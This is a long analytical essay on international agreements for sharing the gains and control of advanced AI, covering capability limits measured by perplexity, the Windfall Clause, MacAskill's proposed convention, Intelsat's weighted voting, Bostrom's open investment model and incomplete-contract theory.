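A limit on what models can do would not go out of date in the same way. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, describes a push for such limits in early October at The Curve, an annual Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, proposed their own version in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want people to keep building smarter AI but to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans.

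In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would let limits on AI capabilities loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show sufficient safeguards. They would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. They argue that companies must share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind, and they cite OpenAI's pause in September, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

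They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the i-th actual token a probability of pᵢ, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln pᵢ over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, on a dataset of OpenAI's internal source code.

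The idea comes from Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist whose proposal for common limits Kaplan described. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most techniques for building AI products only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict enormous amounts of data. If so, measuring prediction gets closer to the source of a model's abilities than testing individual skills does. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) isn't sure perplexity is the right measure for pacing AI. But the researcher considers it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit like MIRI's would miss.

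Perplexity has its own problems as a legal limit. OpenAI measured it on private code, so other companies can't reproduce the scores without that code. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the per-token average unless someone corrects for it. The score also describes a model before post-training, which can add a great deal of capability. Even a perfect measure of prediction wouldn't show how far a model had surpassed people, so someone would still have to decide which score to set as the limit.

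Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies follow the rules, or what would happen to a company that broke them. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of its legal effect so far. The proposal has the backing of OpenAI, a leading developer, but as a substantive commitment it permits every outcome until someone sets a numerical limit. It places the burden of proof on companies by requiring them to demonstrate safeguards before going further, but it doesn't say who would judge whether they had done so. MIRI's draft includes numerical limits and inspectors, but no government backs it.

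### The Windfall Clause and what became of it

Companies can also commit to sharing what they earn. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company would make the promise before it had any serious prospect of such profits.

The amount a company owes rises with its profits as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. Because the rate never exceeds 50 percent, a company would always gain by earning more.

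Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise like this is cheap to make early. They suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year forever. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they estimate the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. Their inputs seem to give roughly $1 billion instead, but that is still small for a large technology company.

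The low expected cost also supports their legal argument. Directors of American companies have a duty to act in the company's interests, and courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million earlier that year, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

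O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing windfall profits and letting elected politicians spend the money might be better overall, but note that the clause needs only the consent of individual companies and could send money abroad. They also worry that companies could escape the clause through loopholes or creative accounting. The clause fixes how much a company gives away, but they leave open who would distribute the money, so someone would still have to design a procedure for deciding who gets it.

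*Democratising AI* (2023) still described the Windfall Clause as a proposal that companies could adopt voluntarily, and there is no sign that any major AI company did. One likely reason is that a company that signs and then loses the race gets nothing from the winner. In Moorhouse's model, by contrast, each power gives up part of its winnings in exchange for protection if it loses. Waiting also raises the expected cost of signing, which is ten times as high when the chance of a windfall is 10 percent as when it is 1 percent.

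By 2026 the debate had moved from profits to ownership. In April OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund. Under a framework described in Fortune (2026), AI companies would start the fund by voluntarily donating shares to the federal government, and industry estimates put the donations at 1 to 5 percent of each company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that talks on such a deal were at an early stage. OpenAI hoped other AI companies would hand over similar stakes, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and Anthropic had supported a related idea for giving people capital accounts.

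A stake pays out much sooner than the Windfall Clause. If a company distributed all its profits, a 5 percent stake would give the public 5 percent of them from the first dollar. In the 2060 example, the stake would pay more than the clause until annual profits reached about $3.4 trillion. At $5 trillion, the clause would pay nearly twice as much. The stake would benefit only Americans, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues considered the ability to share money internationally one of the clause's main advantages.

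Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed requiring AI companies to give up far more. His June 2026 bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares and give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. OpenAI's plan would mainly share the money from AI, while the bill would also give the public a say in how the companies use AI.

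## Agreeing on who decides: conventions, votes, vetoes and amendment rules

Having a say in later decisions matters most for questions nobody can answer yet, such as who should own the deuterium in the oceans, a possible fuel for fusion power. In an unfinished research note for Forethought, William MacAskill proposes that the US commit now to pausing frontier AI development for a month when an intelligence explosion begins, and to using that month to host a convention that drafts treaties.

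### MacAskill's convention

A panel of leading experts would declare that an intelligence explosion had begun. The panel would use benchmarks covering AI capabilities, investment in AI and the wider economy as a guide, but its members would make the final decision. MacAskill wants the declaration to come while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for example by refusing to supply essential equipment, or by threatening to steal model weights or even to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it shouldn't come until politicians can see that an intelligence explosion is close and AI is good enough to help the delegates think.

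Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and didn't try to steal model weights. MacAskill expects the US to dominate the convention anyway, much as it wrote nearly all of the UN Charter, and doubts that a more equal convention is politically feasible. The US could pause and stay ahead if its lead were much longer than a month, and pausing would give rivals less reason to steal models or attack first. To hold the US to its promise, machine-learning researchers could agree among themselves to stop work after the declaration unless the US followed the plan. That threat weakens as AI does more of the research.

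The alternative MacAskill takes most seriously is to start regulating substantive issues now, since even minimal rules might be enough to discourage racing and theft. He replies that delegates who wait will have better AI advice and a clearer picture of what is coming, and that more people will be aware of the possibility by then. Planning a convention might also speed up the early work, since most of a new country's constitution is usually drafted well before the convention meets.

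These are good reasons to expect better-informed treaties but weaker reasons to expect fair ones, because AI advice and a clearer picture of the situation help the leading country at least as much as the others. In Moorhouse's model of two rival powers, a delay does little harm while the race is still open but great harm once it is nearly decided, so the case for the convention depends heavily on when the panel acts.

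There may be no good moment, because the evidence that finally convinces politicians could also be evidence that one country is far ahead. METR's assessment of Anthropic would already give such a panel plenty to argue about. MacAskill accepts that the plan helps only if the takeoff lasts months or a few years, and he considers one lasting days or weeks very unlikely.

A commenter on the note raised a different problem. Governments that don't believe in an intelligence explosion might make large concessions because they never expect to have to honour them. Their signatures would be easy to collect, but they might try to back out as soon as the panel made its declaration.

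Regulating now looks better for questions where more information wouldn't change the answer much. For example, governments can agree without superintelligent advice that nobody should steal model weights. They probably need to know more before they divide up resources that nobody has identified yet, so a convention makes more sense for those, provided that the weaker countries have some power when it meets. MacAskill doesn't specify how the delegates would vote, or what would happen if the month ended without a treaty.

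### Why rules can be easier to agree on than results

Delegates who disagree about who should own the oceans' deuterium may still agree on how to decide. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explain why in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine people choosing a voting rule for a long series of decisions. Nobody can predict whether they will be in the majority on any particular issue, so nobody knows which rule would favour them. Each person therefore has an interest in choosing a rule that works well for an average member, just as players can agree on the rules of a game before they start playing.

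Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that a group that already dominates and expects to keep winning has no economic reason to give the others an equal vote. Their argument therefore fails when everyone can see who is going to win, and Moorhouse's case for fixed shares fails in much the same circumstances.

It also requires many votes, so that a member who loses one can expect to win another. An AI convention might hold one vote that matters more than all the others combined. MacAskill would bundle the issues into a single convention, which helps a little because a country that loses on space resources might win on digital minds.

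Once people are willing to choose a rule, they still have to decide how many members must consent before a decision passes. Buchanan and Tullock weigh two costs. When few members have to consent, each member runs a high risk that the others will impose something harmful. Raising the number reduces this cost, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree. But the time and effort of reaching agreement go up. If C(k) is the expected cost of being outvoted when k members must consent, and D(k) is the cost of reaching a decision, the best rule for a member is the k that minimises

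C(k) + D(k).

Suppose, for illustration, that among nine countries C(k) is 10(9 − k) and D(k) is k². Requiring five consents then gives a total of 40 + 25 = 65, the lowest for any number of consents. If being outvoted does twice as much harm, C(k) doubles and unanimity becomes the best rule, with a total of 81.

In practice, the time and effort spent bargaining would rise more steeply than k² as the rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs only five votes out of nine, its supporters can replace a country that asks for too much, but if it needs all nine, each country can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock think a large group would almost never reach unanimous agreement.

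Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that create or take away property rights, and a lower threshold for most government business. Dividing up sunlight and stars would create property rights on an enormous scale, which favours a high threshold. But a month of haggling would also do more harm than usual during an intelligence explosion. In the example, the best rule is still five out of nine if the losses from being outvoted and the losses from bargaining both double, so high stakes alone don't determine the threshold. The theory also gives simple majority no special status, and Buchanan and Tullock see little reason to prefer 51 percent to 49.

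Letting one person or body decide takes the least time and effort. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, argues that nobody would rationally agree to this for important decisions if they thought the decider might harm them. So an expert panel that only declares that an intelligence explosion has begun is easier to accept than one that also divides the proceeds.

### How Intelsat weighted its votes

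Forethought's proposals for an international AI project borrow from Intelsat, which the US and its allies set up in 1964 to build a global network of communications satellites. The US had the technology to build one alone, but it wanted partners, mainly for the propaganda value of a shared system during the Cold War. It also wanted to keep control.

Intelsat members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance domestic calls as well as international ones, so calls between the US mainland and places like Hawaii raised the American share. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent.

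The treaty itself, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives the US a slightly different starting quota of 61.0 percent. With that figure, the nineteen members' quotas add up to exactly 100. It also fits the floor better. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes between them, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, which would leave the US with 83 percent of 61.0, or 50.6. If the US had started with 60.1, it would have ended up with 49.9 and lost its majority.

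A simple majority of votes decided ordinary questions, so the US could win those alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more votes, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches. For these, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. The other members together held only 39 points, so none of these decisions could pass without the US, but the US also needed allies.

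The American negotiators had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans. Those three countries held a combined 8.5 points, so reaching 12.5 also required at least one European vote. But if a deadlock lasted 60 days, the requirement for some of the fourteen decisions dropped to 8.5, which the three could meet without a European vote. Britain, with 8.4 points, could not meet it alone.

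The thresholds did not change as the quotas shrank. If new members had taken their full 17 percent, Canada, Australia and Japan would together have had about 7.1 points, and the US would have needed another partner even after 60 days.

It is hard to tell how much any of this affected Intelsat's decisions, because most of them were unanimous. The agreement required members to try for unanimity first, and a member had little reason to force a vote it expected to lose. The US depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since the Netherlands and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that it can't currently replace. Forethought thinks this would give allies more bargaining power now, though it might make negotiations slower.

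### Counting votes in the draft AGI treaty

MacAskill's draft treaty for an international AGI project keeps Intelsat's weighted votes but replaces the 12.5-point margin with a two-thirds majority. The US would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be reserved for cooperating countries, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale, including to companies, which would get no votes. The draft doesn't specify which shares count toward the two-thirds majority, so it is unclear how much support the US would need from other shareholders.

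Forethought doesn't publish the calculations in this table, which follow from the percentages in its draft.

| Shares that count | US portion | What the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points, but only founders vote | 52.0% | All eight other founders, if their stakes are equal |
| All 100 points, and countries hold and vote every share | 52.0% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| 77 points, because companies hold the 23 for sale | 67.5% | Nobody |
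| 67 points, because the reserved shares have no votes either | 77.6% | Nobody |

If the eight stakes were equal, each would be 1.875 points. If only founders voted, losing New Zealand's vote, for example, would leave them with 65.1 points, short of the 66.7 they need. Each of the eight could therefore use its veto to demand concessions, as Buchanan and Tullock describe.

The US might not have to wait for companies to buy their shares. If unsold shares don't count, the total on the first day is only 77 points, and the US could rewrite the treaty before any new member had a chance to join.

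The plan's summary includes a separate founders' vote that would prevent this, but the draft text leaves it out. The vote requires six of the nine founders, so the US would need five others to agree, and any four of the other eight could block it. The omission is probably a mistake, but it removes the only protection that doesn't depend on how people count the equity.

Intelsat's old formula would also have worked. If a major decision needed the US vote plus 12.5 points, and only founders voted, the US would need support from seven of the eight equal founders. If a deadlock lowered the margin to 8.5 points, the US would need five. Companies buying shares would not change either number.

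The draft's voting rules give the other countries little protection if the US breaks the treaty. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the vote, and the others can't reach that without the US, so the US could veto any action against itself. Forethought relies on hardware instead. Half the project's data centres would be outside the US, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all of them. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them.

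### Whether a voting rule survives a vote on itself

If the US could amend the treaty alone, it could also abolish the two-thirds rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) studied when voters will use a voting rule to replace that same rule. They assume that every member has one vote and a proposal passes if at least s members support it. Member i expects to support a future proposal with probability pᵢ and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. The rule s is "self-stable" if, for every alternative rule, fewer than s members prefer the alternative.

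When all members are equally likely to support change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule (with an even number of members, requiring exactly half is also self-stable). Even members who each support only one proposal in a hundred don't want a higher threshold, because when opinions divide, each member is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller one and so wants the larger group to win.

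Differences between members can make every rule unstable. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three members of a group of five each have a 1 in 2 chance of supporting a proposal, the fourth has a 3 in 8 chance and the fifth a 3 in 16 chance. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is two, the fourth and fifth members have enough votes to raise it to three. If it is three, the first three have enough votes to lower it back to two. The first four would vote to lower a threshold of four, and nobody wants one or five.

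The published version, *Choosing How to Choose* (2004), therefore calls using the same rule for ordinary business and amendments "dangerously simplistic". Barbera and Jackson show that majority rule for ordinary business always survives if changing it takes unanimity. In any group, at least one member doesn't want the threshold raised and at least one doesn't want it lowered, so neither change can pass.

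A two-thirds amendment rule offers less protection. Suppose 5 members of a 16-person group almost always oppose change and the other 11 almost always support it. The 11 would like proposals to pass with fewer than half the votes, and they can lower the voting threshold because they make up just over two-thirds of the group.

An amendment rule that is easier to satisfy than the rule it protects is worse still. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, voters lowered it to 55 percent with 53.4 percent in favor, which was less than either the old threshold or the new one.

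Barbera and Jackson give every member an equal vote, but AI proposals with a 52 percent shareholder do not. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that assumption and reaches a much more pessimistic result. Among rules under which extra support can never defeat a proposal, only dictatorship is sure to survive a vote on itself if each member is equally likely to support or oppose any future proposal, independently of the others, and may vote either way when indifferent.

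For example, suppose three countries, A, B and C, decide by majority, so each gets its way three-quarters of the time. Someone proposes that measures should pass only when A and B both agree. A and B would still get their way three-quarters of the time, so they are indifferent to the change. If they happen to vote for it, C loses all its influence. A and B are also indifferent to a further change that lets either of them pass a measure alone. Once they adopt it, A can use that power to make itself the sole decider.

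This chain stops at the start if indifferent countries always vote to keep the current rule. A country that thought a few moves ahead would probably refuse the first step. Gafni studies far-sighted voters separately. The result is better evidence that weighted voting can collapse than that it usually will.

Gafni also doubts that a separate amendment rule helps much. Ordinary decisions include budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls those may be able to make the amendment rule ineffective. In Intelsat, budgets were among the decisions the US could not make without allies. MacAskill's draft protects the choice of which company builds AGI and when to deploy a model, but not the budget, so the US could set the project's spending with its 52 percent. A member that objected to how the project was developing might still have a veto over the final model, but the US would already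 have paid to build it.

### What happens when nobody agrees

A veto is worth only as much as the default outcome that follows when a proposal is blocked. Moorhouse's model, in which two powers have 10,000 units to divide, can be used to quantify this.

Suppose the two powers replace their race with a vote. Each has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. The vote is worth 100 units to each side, the same as the race. It might be more peaceful, but a government risk-averse enough to fear the race should fear the vote just as much.

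Now suppose that each side can veto any division, and that each gets half if they don't agree. Neither will accept anything worse than 5,000 units, so the procedure is worth at least that much to both. It could be worth more if they find a trade that both prefer, perhaps because one cares about distant galaxies and the other about resources closer to Earth.

The same vetoes are worth far less if the default is different. This table shows how much a side can secure by refusing every offer, again calculated from Moorhouse's assumptions.

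| Default outcome | Either side, at even odds | Weaker side, when its rival is 99% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| The race resumes | 100 | 1.1 |
| New resources stay off limits | 10 | 10 |
| Each side gets half | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the race resumes, two evenly matched powers may still agree on half each, because both would gain. But neither can insist on it, and the weaker side's veto loses nearly all its value as the other side pulls ahead.

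Keeping new resources off limits would leave each side with the 10 units it controls today. At even odds, both would find that worse than racing, so they would have a strong reason to agree on something. But if one side later became almost certain to win a race, it would be very tempted to ignore the ban, and it would have a similar reason to break a promise of equal halves. Defaults that protect the weaker side well need the most enforcement, because the stronger side gains most by breaking them.

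The default in MacAskill's convention would presumably be the worst of these for the other countries. If the month ended without a treaty, the US could resume development with its lead mostly intact. The other countries could refuse to sign, but they would lose more than the US if the convention failed. MacAskill suggests that the convention could run longer if necessary. A pause that lasted until the delegates agreed would give the other countries much more leverage, but the US would have less reason to promise it.

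The US had a favourable default at Intelsat too. Under the agreement in the UK Treaty Series, the interim rules stayed in force until the members replaced them, which they did in 1973. The US kept its majority as long as the members failed to agree on new rules, and its negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The 60-day clause set another kind of default. When the members couldn't agree on a launch or a contract, the US needed fewer allies to pass the proposal.

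### Selling votes to anyone who wants them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments gain influence over AGI by buying shares in the company or companies developing it, instead of by negotiating. Investors from all over the world, including the governments of rival powers, could buy these shares. The host country, probably the US, would regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing unsafe products. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell.

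This requires far fewer new rules and institutions than a treaty, because company law already covers votes, boards and dividends, and several large AI developers sell shares to the public. Under Forethought's draft, private investors would get profits but no votes. Bostrom wants them to have both, partly because rich and well-connected shareholders in many countries would then have a personal reason to oppose any government that tried to seize the company.

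One objection is that poor people can't buy many shares. Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If the US nationalised AGI and every American had an equal stake, the figure would be 0.96, because 4.2 percent of the world's people would own all of it.

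That comparison measures ownership, which can be very different from control. Bostrom allows for several classes of share, for example with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million ordinary shares and a thousand with 1,000 votes each, the owners of the special shares would have about 0.1 percent of the company and half the votes. Bostrom says the votes per share are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread. But the plan would let founders and other "key parties" hold the most powerful shares, and the cap of around 20 percent on any one country's holding would have to cover votes as well as shares to limit that country's voting power.

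A company and a treaty body also have different defaults when their members disagree. If shareholders can't agree on whether a new model is safe, the managers can usually carry on. Under MacAskill's draft, a model can't be deployed until two-thirds of the votes support it. Bostrom's arrangement would therefore suit investors who worry about delay, while a government that feared the technology would probably prefer the treaty. The host government could still block a release, but foreign shareholders have no vote on that decision.

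Foreign shareholders would also have no vote if the US broke its promise and seized the company. Bostrom suggests giving a group of countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signals to the company's American data centres. The data centres would run only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, for example, any six could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs, but no country could do so alone. The US might still find a way to bypass the keys, which would leave the foreign shareholders to rely on American courts.

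## How each kind of commitment copes with surprise

Procedural commitments may cope better with surprise than substantive ones. A country that holds a veto or a set of cryptographic keys can respond to events that its negotiators never imagined, whereas a promised share may no longer make sense after such events. Economists have made a careful version of this argument for contracts between companies. However, the argument depends on conditions that an intelligence explosion might not meet, and procedural rights offer little protection against a partner strong enough to ignore the contract.

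### Three forms of surprise

*Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe's 2019 guide to legal tools for agreements made before advanced AI, distinguishes uncertainty, indeterminacy and unfamiliarity. Under uncertainty, people know what could happen but not what will, as with a coin toss. Under indeterminacy, they don't even know what could happen, as when they are about to roll a die with an unknown number of sides and can't tell whether a 7 is possible. Unfamiliarity can remain even when the outcome is certain. In O'Keefe's example, you know you will end up in Uzbekistan but have never been there.

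In Moorhouse's model, the US and China face only uncertainty, in that they don't know which of them will win. Real governments also face indeterminacy, since the most valuable resource might be something no physicist has thought of yet. Digital minds are a case of unfamiliarity, because a government can list "AI systems turn out to be conscious" as a possibility without having any idea what it would be like to share a country with them.

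Contingent terms prescribe a different outcome for each possibility, such as a smaller share if another country catches up. They work well for uncertainty as long as the list of possibilities is short, since twenty yes-or-no questions about the future have over a million possible combinations of answers. Under indeterminacy, the drafters can't write the term because they don't know there is anything to write about. Under unfamiliarity, they can write it but may prescribe something they will regret.

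Drafters also leave out some things they do foresee. O'Keefe points out that negotiating takes time and money, and that parties often can't be sure how a court would read a clause. Sometimes both sides know a fact that neither can prove. Two governments might learn from their spies that one country's AI had overtaken the other's, but if they couldn't show this to an arbitrator, a clause that depended on it might never take effect.

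A simple promise can avoid gaps altogether. "Half each, whatever happens" applies in every situation, including those nobody imagined, but it may work badly in some of them. O'Keefe cites an American case from the 1940s in which a business had taken out a long rental on a neon sign, and wartime limits on lighting at night then made the sign useless. The contract covered this situation but no longer benefited the renter.

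To deal with both problems, O'Keefe recommends that the parties agree now to obey some decisions that they or others will make later, when they know more. Most of the guide is about legal tools for this, such as options and arbitration.

### Who decides when a contract is silent

If a contract doesn't say who makes those later decisions, someone will still make them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of companies on this observation. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else, and they define owning something as holding the residual rights over it. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a certain number of copies of a book, which sells so well that the publisher wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to print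 more.

If a treaty divides sunlight and stars but omits some other resource, whoever physically controls that resource decides what happens to it. A substantive treaty with gaps therefore contains an unwritten procedure that favours whoever reaches an omitted resource first.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) explains with an example why it matters who holds the residual rights. A company wants to build a power plant next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has too many possible impurities for the contract to cover them all. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract permits it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because bringing in coal from elsewhere would be very expensive for the plant.

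Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owners can foresee it without knowing that the problem will be ash, since they know that the contract has gaps and that they will have no other supplier to turn to. They may therefore build the plant equally far from several mines, which wastes money on transport but keeps them from depending on one supplier.

A country that gave up its own AI programme to join an American-led project would be in much the same position as the power plant. It might not know what the US would later demand, but it could tell that it would have little choice but to agree. Unless it had a say in later decisions, it might keep its own programme as insurance. Voting rights and vetoes can therefore be useful even before any surprise, because they make it safer for countries to depend on each other.

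Taking residual rights (the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open) away from people can also give them less reason to come up with improvements. If the power company buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager is now an employee, who has less reason to look for a better way of running the mine because trying it requires permission and the owner may take much of the gain. An AI company that needed nine governments to approve every change might also put less effort into new ideas, including ideas for making its models safer. The theory supports choosing carefully who holds the residual rights, and sometimes the best choice is a single owner.

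An agreement can also shift control when circumstances change. Hart describes work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, who showed that it can be best for a manager to run a company in good times and for the investors to take over in bad ones. Many venture capital contracts give investors control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. An AI agreement could similarly give every member a veto once models passed some threshold of capability. However, no measure of what an AI model can do is as trusted as an accountant's check of a company's earnings.

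### A contract for things nobody can describe

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that this theory has a basic inconsistency. The power company can't describe the impurity that will cause trouble, yet the theory assumes that it can calculate how much it could lose. Maskin and Tirole proved that if people can put probabilities on their possible gains and losses, then under conditions that most of these models satisfy, they can do as well as if they could describe every event in advance. The parties write a contract that specifies how well each side should do, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

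The difficulty is getting both sides to be honest about what the outcome is worth to them. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a procedure for this. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose country A controls a newly discovered mineral that is worth 100 to country B. Both governments know this, but no arbitrator can verify it. Under their contract, B announces what the mineral is worth to it and pays more if the figure is higher, so it is tempted to announce a lower value, such as 60.

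If B claims to value the mineral at 60, A can challenge the figure. B must then pay A a large fine and choose between buying the mineral for 80 and going without. A country that really valued it at 60 would go without, so buying it shows that B lied. If B goes without, the challenge has failed, and A must pay an outsider twice the fine it received. A will therefore challenge only lies, and B, knowing this, tells the truth.

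But the two countries would rather split the money than give it to the outsider. If B expected to get part of it, B might go without the mineral just to make the challenge fail. Maskin therefore replaces the payment with a coin toss, in which A either pays B a huge sum or receives one. B gains nothing on average, but if A is risk-averse, it will still want to avoid the coin toss. Moorhouse's case for sharing resources also depends on risk aversion, so the two powers in that model would be risk-averse too.

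This solution is itself a procedure of announcements, challenges and fines. Maskin and Tirole's result challenges the idea that it matters so much who holds the residual rights, not the practice of leaving details until later. If governments could write contracts like this, a country could secure a good outcome through well-designed rules, without needing control over anything.

Maskin concedes it may be too much to expect people to forecast their own gains and losses. This is a bigger problem for AI than for coal. A power company that can't name the impurity still knows the impurity will cost it money. A government might not know to within a factor of a thousand how much it will value distant galaxies, or whether it will come to see the treatment of digital minds as the most important question. The result therefore covers cases where the parties can't specify the physical facts in advance,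 but not cases where they also can't predict what they will want. The contract also needs someone who can make a country pay its fines.

Hart objects that eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their result, he knew of no real contract that used it. He concluded that people are less rational than either theory assumes. Maskin and Tirole never expected anyone to copy the procedure. They wanted to find out what rational people could achieve, and Maskin adds that ordinary auctions and options often work on similar logic. Still, if companies with expensive lawyers haven't written contracts like this in calm conditions, governments are unlikely to do so during an arms race. So in practice, it probably does matter who decides.

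### What procedures take for granted

The theory of residual rights rests on another assumption that suits coal better than AI. Grossman and Hart suppose that once events have unfolded, the few decisions that matter become clear, both sides understand them equally well, and they can renegotiate at no cost. The surprise is therefore over by the time anyone has to decide. In the coal example, ash remains the problem after the power company has identified it.

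During an intelligence explosion, the delegates might never reach that point, because the facts could change again while they were debating. They could allow themselves less time, but then they would lose much of the benefit of having waited.

The country with the best AI would also probably understand the question best, and the others might have to rely on advice that they could neither check nor fully trust. Moorhouse raises this as a reason to be wary of signing long-term deals early, but it is just as much a reason to be wary of later votes, unless people have learned by then which AI advice to trust.

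A procedure also needs a list of voters, and events can make the list misleading even if nobody changes it. Suppose one member of a nine-country body began following the advice of an AI system that another member had built. The body would still count nine votes, but it might have only eight independent opinions. A member could also split into two countries that both claimed the old seat.

Drafters can also make substantive terms more robust to surprise. Besides promising shares instead of amounts, they can define the total broadly, for example as everything the parties acquire after signing, so that it includes new resources nobody thought to name. Limits on AI are harder to express as proportions, although OpenAI's proposed limit relative to human abilities is an attempt.

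### Three surprises compared

Suppose three countries, A, B and C, expect to have 9,000 units of new resources to divide. They could promise each country 3,000 units, promise each country a third, or agree to let any two of them decide the division by majority vote once they know what resources there are. If everything goes as they expect, the two promises give the same result. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

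| Surprise | 3,000 units each | A third each | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 90,000 units | 81,000 units belong to nobody | 30,000 units each | Any two can take 45,000 each |
| A fourth country, D, has a strong claim | D gets nothing | D gets nothing | D gets whatever two members give it |
| A becomes able to seize everything | A must give up 6,000 units | A must give up 6,000 units | A must accept whatever B and C decide |

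When the total is ten times larger than expected, the fixed amounts cover only a tenth of it, and whoever controls the rest keeps it. If country A controls the rest, it ends up with 84,000 units and the other two have 3,000 each. Fixed amounts would also fail if the total were much smaller than expected. For example, the three countries couldn't each receive 3,000 units from a total of 900.

The majority vote covers all 90,000 units, but any two countries can split them and leave out the third. If every pair is equally likely to form, each country has a two-thirds chance of getting about 45,000 units and a one-third chance of getting almost nothing, which is counted here as 1 unit. On Moorhouse's assumptions about risk, that gamble is worth the same to a country as a guaranteed 1,265 units. This is less than the 3,000 units it would get from a fixed amount, and far less than the 30,000 it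 would get from a fixed share.

This is the worst case for voting, because it assumes that two members always take everything. Countries that expected to vote together many more times might well divide the resources evenly. But the fixed share doesn't need such goodwill to cope with surprises about the size of the total, so here it is more robust than voting, contrary to the usual claim that procedures are more robust.

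The vote does better when D turns up. Giving all four countries a quarter under either promise would require A, B and C to give up 750 units each, and any of them could refuse if amendments required unanimity. Under majority rule, two members are enough to make room for D.

However, A and B may not want to make D a full member, because if decisions then took three votes out of four, they could no longer settle matters between themselves. They would probably prefer to offer D some resources without a vote, and they would offer more if D could cause them trouble, for instance by refusing to sell them chip-making equipment. Digital minds might get nothing, and the same is true of a poor country with nothing to withhold.

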